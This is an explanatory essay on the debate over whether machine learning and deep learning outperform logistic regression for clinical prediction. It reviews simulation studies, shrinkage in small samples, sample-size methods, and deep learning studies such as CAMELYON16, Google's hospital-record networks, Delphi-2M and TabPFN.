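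Austin, Harrell and Steyerberg (2021), in *Predictive performance of machine and statistical learning methods*, made a fairer comparison using patients from hospitals in Ontario. They built models to predict death within 30 days, using 33 predictors for 9,484 patients with a heart attack and 28 predictors for 8,240 with heart failure. They tested the models on patients from a later period, 7,000 with a heart attack and 7,608 with heart failure.

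They compared logistic regression, lasso, ridge regression, boosted trees, random forests and bagged trees, which are like a random forest except that every split can use any predictor. They tuned all six, and used flexible curves for continuous predictors in ordinary logistic regression. They fitted each method to the real deaths, used its predicted risks to simulate new deaths for every patient, and then used all six methods to predict the simulated deaths. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method used to simulate deaths.

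The table shows which methods tended to do best. The Brier score is the average squared error from the decomposition above, so lower is better.

| Method that generated the deaths | Highest AUC | Lowest Brier score | Best calibration, heart attack | Best calibration, heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, lasso or ridge | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Lasso, just ahead of logistic regression | Boosting, lasso and logistic regression |
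| Boosted trees | Boosting and logistic regression* | Boosting and logistic regression | Logistic regression, just ahead of boosting | Boosting and logistic regression |
| Random forest or bagged trees | Boosting and logistic regression* | Random forest | Random forest | Lasso and ridge |

*In heart failure, random forests were also among the best.

When the simulated deaths came from a lasso or ridge model, lasso and ridge roughly matched ordinary logistic regression on AUC and Brier score. Bagged trees did poorly even when the simulated deaths came from bagged trees.

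No method was best on every measure under every model used to generate the outcomes, so doing best on one data set doesn't show that a method is better in general. But logistic regression usually came close to the best method even when trees had generated the outcomes. This supports van Smeden's view more strongly than if logistic regression had done best on outcomes generated by a logistic model. The results support boosted trees almost as well, since they also did well under most of the generating models.

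Austin and colleagues warn that the results may not hold with much smaller samples or many more predictors. The tree-based models used to simulate outcomes were also fitted to data from real cardiovascular patients. If those patients' risks followed smooth curves with few interactions, the fitted trees would have roughly matched that pattern, and regression could easily have reproduced it. The methods could rank differently for a disease in which predictors interact strongly.

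The simulations are also not fully independent of the 2019 review, because Steyerberg co-wrote the review and both of these studies. Silvey and Liu, who worked separately, found a clearer advantage for boosting.

### Classifying patients and estimating risks

Van Smeden distinguishes classifying patients, for instance as high or low risk, from estimating each patient's risk. Classifying patients requires a threshold, and choosing one implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary treatment. Hand noted that most comparisons of classifiers treated both mistakes as equally serious. A risk estimate leaves that judgement to the doctor and patient, who may weigh the harms differently.

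Estimating risks accurately may also require more patients than classifying them. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a risk above 10%, and a group of similar patients has a true risk of 20%. In a sample of 100 of them, the observed frequency would usually be between 12% and 28%. That is enough to place the group above the threshold, but not to tell a patient whether the risk is nearer one in eight or one in four. Narrowing the range to between 16% and 24% takes about 400 patients. Classification loses this advantage for groups close to the threshold, where it also requires precise estimates.

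The sample sizes from van der Ploeg and colleagues and from Silvey and Liu concern AUC, so they may be too low for a model whose risks have to be calibrated. Van Smeden and his co-authors argued in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) that poorly calibrated algorithms, whether regression or machine learning, can mislead doctors and harm patients.

### Penalties do not rescue small samples

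A common remedy for overfitting is shrinkage, which pulls a regression's coefficients towards zero so that its predictions become less extreme. Van Smeden cites a simulation study he co-wrote as evidence against relying on shrinkage in small samples. The study first appeared as *On the variability of regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models* (Van Calster, van Smeden and Steyerberg, 2019), and the final version is *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020).

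They simulated 60 scenarios with 3 to 50 events per variable, drew 1,000 development samples for each scenario, and tested every model on a million simulated patients. On average, shrinkage brought the calibration slope closer to the ideal of 1, but it usually made the slope vary more from sample to sample. The table, calculated from their results, shows the factor by which the slope typically missed 1 in one scenario, where there were five uncorrelated predictors and half of the patients had the outcome.

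| Method | 30 patients (3 events per variable) | 100 patients (10) | 500 patients (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Ridge | 9.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Lasso | 57 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Uniform shrinkage, estimated by bootstrapping | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Firth's correction | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With 30 patients, ridge and lasso did much worse than no shrinkage, and no method was acceptable. Shrinkage made little difference with 500 patients.

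Most of the methods also tended to shrink coefficients less when more shrinkage was necessary. One formula in the study shows why. It multiplies every coefficient by (χ² − k) / χ², where χ² measures how well the model fits the development data and k is the number of candidate coefficients. With k = 5 and χ² = 20, the factor is 0.75. If chance makes the predictors look stronger than they are, χ² might rise to 40 and the factor to 0.875. The formula then shrinks the exaggerated coefficients less, when it should shrink them more. Firth's correction, which adjusts for the small-sample bias of ordinary logistic regression, was the exception. It tended to shrink more when more shrinkage was necessary, but its effect was small.

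This result counts against careless regression as much as against machine learning. An analyst with 30 patients cannot make a regression trustworthy by switching to the lasso. Van Calster and colleagues recommend collecting more data, dropping predictors in advance or not building a model. They did not test trees or neural networks, and left open whether machine learning has the same problem. Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2023) reply that much of the criticism concerns standard forms of shrinkage, and that other forms can do better.

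### Sample size since 2025

Van Smeden has since shared a paper that applies the sample-size argument to AI in general. Richard Riley led the work, and van Smeden is one of its 17 authors. *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) says that most AI studies give no reason for their sample size and often use too little data to train or evaluate a model. It describes seven ways in which this harms training, evaluation and performance, and points to existing software for calculating minimum sample sizes.

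Sample size calculations have been easier for regression. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* notes that the requirements for other methods often differ substantially and are harder to determine. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026; van Smeden is not an author) offers a way to calculate them for any method. Researchers assume a true model, simulate thousands of data sets of a given size, apply their chosen method to each, and measure how far the resulting models fall short of the true one. They might, for example, look for a sample size that gives a 90% chance of a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

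Which method does better depends on the true model researchers assume. Assuming a simple weighted sum tends to favour regression, while assuming strong interactions may favour a random forest.

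## The debate with proponents of deep learning in medicine

Van Smeden has mostly criticized deep learning by commenting on particular papers rather than debating a named opponent. In November 2019 he posted a thread about a guide in the medical journal *JAMA*, written by researchers at Google Health, on how to read articles that use machine learning. He praised the guide but doubted its advice on sample size and regularization, which covers techniques, such as shrinkage, that restrain a flexible model to reduce overfitting.

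The point matters because deep networks often have far more coefficients than there are patients, and regularization is the usual answer to that objection. In van Smeden's simulations, first released the same year, the lasso and ridge regression were least reliable in the smallest samples, where analysts need them most. These results are a reason for caution with small data sets, but they don't prove that regularization fails in deep networks, because the simulations covered only regression and neural networks have other forms of regularization, such as stopping the training early.

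### The lymph-node competition

In 2018 van Smeden, Ben Van Calster and Rolf Groenwold published a letter in *JAMA* about CAMELYON16, a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Teams developed their algorithms on 270 digitized microscope slides, 110 of which contained cancer. The organizers tested 32 algorithms on another 129 slides, and the AUCs ranged from 0.556 to 0.994. They also asked 11 pathologists to judge the test slides in about two hours, and another pathologist to judge them without a time limit.

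| | Time for 129 slides | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | | 0.994 |
| Five best algorithms, average | | 0.960 |
| One pathologist, no time limit | about 30 hours | 0.966 |
| Eleven pathologists, average | about 2 hours | 0.810 |

The eleven pathologists had less than a minute per slide, while the one without a time limit took about 14 minutes. Time pressure probably explains much of the gap between the algorithms and the panel, although a single unhurried pathologist is weak evidence. In practice, pathologists can also order an extra stain that makes tumour cells easier to see, but they could not do so in the test. The best of 32 algorithms on a given set of slides will also usually look a little better than it is, because luck partly determines which one ranks first.

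Van Smeden and several co-authors later cited the letter in *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* (Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues, 2020). They argue that comparing an algorithm with doctors who see only the image is of little use, because in practice doctors also know something about the patient. They add that such studies seldom test algorithms on new populations. Of 82 studies in a review of deep learning on medical images, only 20 tested the algorithm in an external cohort, and only 14 compared it with health professionals there. CAMELYON16 had the same weakness, since its training and test slides came from the same two Dutch hospitals, one of them UMC Utrecht.

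These objections concern the comparison with humans and do not affect van Smeden's exemption for images. The 19 best algorithms in the competition all used deep neural networks, so the choice of method clearly mattered on this task.

The competition also shows why sample size is hard to judge for images. A deep network can learn more from 270 slides than the number suggests, because software can cut each slide into thousands of small patches, and two students had outlined the tumours by hand for pathologists to check. Several of the leading teams also started from networks already trained on other images. Still, patches from one slide resemble each other, so thousands of them provide much less information than thousands of patients.

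### The argument for raw records

In a 2018 *JAMA* commentary, Andrew Beam and Isaac Kohane, two Harvard researchers in biomedical informatics, placed prediction methods on a continuous scale, which gave proponents a useful way to describe what deep learning changes. They argued that there is "never a specific threshold wherein a model suddenly becomes machine learning" (quoted in Black, 2018, *Demystifying Big Data and Machine Learning for Healthcare*). *Navigating Statistical Modeling and Machine Learning*, an essay on the biostatistician Frank Harrell's website, calls the scale a "spectrum of human intermediation". It runs from models that people mostly specify to models that learn most of their structure from data.

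The regression for ovarian tumours described earlier is close to the human end, because analysts chose its six predictors and decided which could have nonlinear effects. A random forest given the same six predictors would be further from that end, because it can find nonlinear effects and interactions without analysts specifying them. A deep network that takes raw microscope slides as input is further still, because analysts don't specify which features of a cell to measure.

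Van Smeden would hardly object to any of this, having called the division between machine learning and statistics a false dichotomy. The disagreement is about whether to start from tabular data. A hospital record contains thousands of measurements, prescriptions and notes in a particular order. To fit a regression, somebody has to reduce it to one row per patient, which usually means dropping most of the variables, much of the timing and all of the free text. Comparing methods on the finished table cannot show what was lost in making it. Van Smeden could therefore be right that the methods perform equally well on tabular data, even if a hospital that uses only tabular data gets worse predictions than it could.

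### Google's study of whole hospital records

The best-known attempt to demonstrate this came from Google and three American universities. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) used data from 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 patients at two medical centres. They gave the networks each patient's entire record, including doctors' notes, as a sequence of small pieces of data, averaging more than 200,000 per stay by discharge. They tested the networks on about a tenth of the stays, held out from training.

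| Outcome and time of prediction | Deep learning, AUC at hospitals A and B | Traditional model, AUC at hospitals A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, 24 hours after admission | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.85 and 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days, at discharge | 0.77 and 0.76 | 0.70 and 0.68 |
| Stay of at least 7 days, 24 hours after admission | 0.86 and 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.74 |

Gains of 0.07 to 0.11 are much larger than most in the published comparisons on tabular data. They would also make a practical difference at hospital A, where staff using the network to find patients likely to die would have to examine 7.4 patients for each one who died, compared with 14.3 using the traditional model.

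One patient's record shows where the extra information can come from. A day after admission, the network estimated the risk of death at 19.9% and the traditional model estimated it at 9.3%. The patient died ten days after admission. The network had used data on antibiotics, a nurse's assessment of the risk of pressure ulcers, and notes about fluid around the lungs caused by cancer. The traditional model relied mainly on pulse and blood tests. The case shows that the notes contained relevant facts that the traditional model never received, but it cannot show which model is better calibrated, since some patients with a true risk of 9.3% also die.

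The comparison's weak point is its baseline. The traditional model for death was a logistic regression with 28 factors, so the networks both used a different method and had far more information. Steele and colleagues' study of coronary patients had the same problem, and there a regression with access to more variables closed the performance gap.

Google's researchers also trained two stronger kinds of regression, which are described in teaching slides from Mahidol University in Thailand. One was a logistic regression that used all the available predictors but ignored their order in time. The other sorted the predictors into five periods by how recently they had been recorded, which preserved some of the timing that a simple table loses. These regressions are the better comparison for the networks because they use more similar information, so any difference in performance comes mainly from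 the method. The only regressions in the main results table are the smaller ones, so the gaps it shows can't be attributed to deep learning alone.

Besides accuracy, Rajkomar and colleagues emphasize that their networks needed no expert to select variables or to make the two hospitals' records uniform. They cite a common estimate that 80% of the work in building a model goes into preparing the data. This is a good argument for deep learning even if a large regression predicts equally well, because a hospital that wants models for fifty outcomes cannot build fifty tables by hand. But the test patients came from the same two hospitals as the training patients, so the study does not show how a trained network would perform elsewhere.

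### Harrell's criticism of a similar model

*Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, a blog post by Harrell whose reading list includes slides by van Smeden, criticizes a deep learning model by Avati and colleagues. They used 13,654 features from hospital records to find patients who were near death and might benefit from palliative care. The model had a C-index of 0.93. Harrell contrasts it with a logistic regression by Horne and colleagues that predicted death within 30 days from age, sex and ordinary blood tests, and had a C-index of 0.87.

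Harrell mainly objects to the deep learning model's calibration. Patients for whom it predicted a 20% risk actually had a risk below 10%. He concludes that its worse calibration more than cancelled out its better ranking.

That conclusion goes too far. The two studies had different patients and predicted death over different periods, so the difference of 0.06 doesn't show how much better either method is. Harrell also concedes that Horne and colleagues published no detailed calibration curve, so it is hard to know whether their model was better calibrated. An analyst can often repair poor calibration by replacing each predicted risk with the observed frequency, for example replacing 20% with 9% if 9% of the patients given a 20% risk died. This doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't repair a poor ranking.

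Harrell's other complaints are harder to answer. Avati and colleagues included patients who died only if they had at least 12 months of earlier data, which excluded people who died soon after entering the health system. A doctor using the model would not know which patients to exclude this way. Harrell also worries that a network may use some of the thousands of procedure codes as proxies for private insurance, and so carry existing inequalities into decisions about care. This is much less likely with the 20 or so predictors in the blood-test model, and a doctor can see how each of them affects the result.

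John, Kim and colleagues (2024) later compared the methods on the same records, predicting the onset of disease from coded entries without the free text. Logistic regression and boosting performed well compared with deep learning, especially in external validation. The researchers note that deep learning has had difficulty with such data because there are so many possible codes and most patients have only a few of them. Their result suggests that deep learning's advantage in hospital records, where it exists, depends heavily on notes and other material that a table leaves out, and that a large number of columns is not enough to produce it.

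### Delphi-2M

In September 2025 the dispute turned to Delphi-2M, a model that uses the same kind of network as ChatGPT. It predicts a person's next diagnosis and its timing from their earlier diagnoses, much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a text from the words before it. According to Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop*, the model covers 1,258 diseases and also uses age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

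Its developers trained it on 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-term British health study, and tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its coefficients. This is a far more demanding test than most clinical models get. One of the developers, Fitzgerald, told Diagnostics World News (2025) that there was a "very marginal loss in prediction across the board".

For most diseases, Delphi-2M was about as accurate as existing models built for that disease alone. Many such models are regressions, so van Smeden would expect roughly this result for any single disease. But Delphi-2M reaches this accuracy without some of the measurements that a specialized model can use, such as the cholesterol and blood pressure readings in QRISK3. It also replaces dozens of separate models and can generate whole artificial health histories, which a logistic regression for one outcome cannot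 do.

Mark van de Wiel, a statistician who has defended some forms of shrinkage against criticism by van Smeden and his co-authors, examined the results in *From Data to Diagnosis* (2025), written for the Dutch statistical society VVSOR. He called the model a great technical achievement but questioned how its developers measured its accuracy. The headline figure for predicting the next event was about 76%. He objected that the developers had inserted artificial "healthy" events into the histories, which makes predictions for healthy people look better, and that the figure does not measure how well the model predicts when an event will happen.

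The model was about 70% accurate ten years ahead, but van de Wiel could not tell whether the test included people who developed diabetes sooner. Predicting who will first develop diabetes more than ten years from now is difficult, and a fair test of it has to leave those people out. Including them makes the task much easier, because some are about to get the disease. He also pointed out that the model doesn't show how uncertain each prediction is. He thought it was more useful to insurers and health planners, who average over many people, than to doctors.

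Van Smeden also wrote a post about Delphi-2M. According to VVSOR's summary, he raised concerns about poor calibration for rare diseases and the lack of any reference to joint models. These statistical models describe linked processes together, such as repeated measurements and the timing of a disease, and can also generate disease trajectories.

Calibration errors are easiest to overlook for rare diseases. Suppose that one person in 10,000 will develop a disease, and that a model overestimates everyone's risk threefold, which leaves the AUC unchanged. The average error is only 0.02 percentage points and would hardly show on a calibration plot. But among a million people the model would predict 300 cases where 100 occur, and a screening programme planned around it would be three times too large. Checking calibration for each of more than 1,000 diseases, many of them rare, is a lot of work.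 A regression for a rare disease can have the same fault, so this criticism isn't specific to deep learning. The point about joint models does concern the choice of method, because only a comparison with a joint model would show how much the new network adds to older ways of modelling disease histories.

### Pretrained models for tables

Delphi-2M still needed data from hundreds of thousands of people. Another kind of deep learning is designed for small tables, so it competes more directly with logistic regression. The best-known example is TabPFN, a network that researchers in Freiburg first released in 2022. They generated millions of artificial tables, each with a different random rule connecting the predictors to the outcome. They hid some of the outcomes in each table and trained the network to fill them in from the remaining rows.

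A hospital that uses TabPFN gives it a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's row. The network then returns a probability for the new patient in one step. It normally keeps the coefficients it learned from the artificial tables and uses the hospital's past patients as examples, without further training.

This could weaken the argument from data hunger. Like regression, TabPFN starts with assumptions about the form of the relationships, but it learned them from the artificial tables, and they allow for curves and interactions. Pretraining should therefore lower the variance without the bias that comes from assuming a straight line, though it adds bias of its own if real patients differ too much from the artificial data.

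The sample sizes that van der Ploeg and colleagues and Silvey and Liu calculated don't apply to pretrained models, because those studies examined methods that learn each table from scratch. A pretrained model has already ranked first on the clinical tasks in the TabBioMed benchmark. Because the data are tabular, this result challenges van Smeden's 2019 statement more directly than any result from images or hospital notes. The ranking alone doesn't show how large the model's lead over a well-specified regression is, or how well calibrated the model is.

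TabPFN is also harder to share than a logistic regression, which researchers can print in an article as a short formula that any hospital can use. In its basic form, TabPFN needs the original patients' data for every prediction, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sharing that data.

### Where the two sides agree

Beam, whose scale gave proponents of deep learning some of their vocabulary, has repeatedly written with van Smeden. Both contributed to a 2020 paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, who accept that machine learning could transform diagnosis but find that nobody has properly measured the benefit of most proposals. They also criticize the poor methods researchers used to develop many traditional models. They consider these models fairly harmless because hardly anyone uses them, but fear that enthusiasm for machine learning could bring equally poor models into practice.

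They are more sceptical about using machine learning to choose the best treatment for an individual. A prediction model learns what happened to patients under the care they received. Choosing a treatment requires an estimate of what would have happened under different care, and neither more data nor a more complex algorithm can provide that without further assumptions. Van de Wiel raised a similar objection to using Delphi-2M for medical decisions, and the objection applies equally to logistic regression.

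In 2023 Beam and van Smeden joined Samuel Finlayson in writing a comment for *JAMA Pediatrics*, *Machine Learning and Statistics in Clinical Research Articles*. Its subtitle is "Moving Past the False Dichotomy", the phrase van Smeden had used in Lausanne. Both men also worked on the *TRIPOD+AI statement* by Collins, Moons and colleagues, a reporting guideline that updates guidance from 2015 and lists what researchers should report about a prediction model. It covers both regression and machine learning, so the same requirements apply whatever a study calls its method.

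Some researchers at van Smeden's own institution, UMC Utrecht, have gone further in accepting complex models. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), listed on UMC Utrecht's research portal and published in the January 2026 volume of the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, defends models whose workings are too complex for their users to follow. Explainable AI techniques are meant to reveal why such a model made a prediction, but the paper warns that doctors may mistake these explanations for causes. They may then trust a bad model because its explanation sounds plausible, or reject a good one because its explanation conflicts with what they know. The paper recommends basing trust on rigorous validation and on studies of whether the model improves decisions.

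In August 2025, Van Smeden, who directs an AI methods lab at UMC Utrecht, announced a preprint on what explainable AI can reveal. It uses a framework by the statistician Galit Shmueli that separates describing, predicting and explaining.

If trust should depend on validation, the readable coefficients of logistic regression are no longer the advantage they have traditionally been. Harrell would be reluctant to give up that advantage, because a model that uses stand-ins for private insurance might pass an ordinary validation. Insurance may well predict who survives, so using it could raise the AUC. To find the problem, researchers would have to check the predictions separately for insured and uninsured patients and ask whether the model leads doctors to treat the two groups differently.
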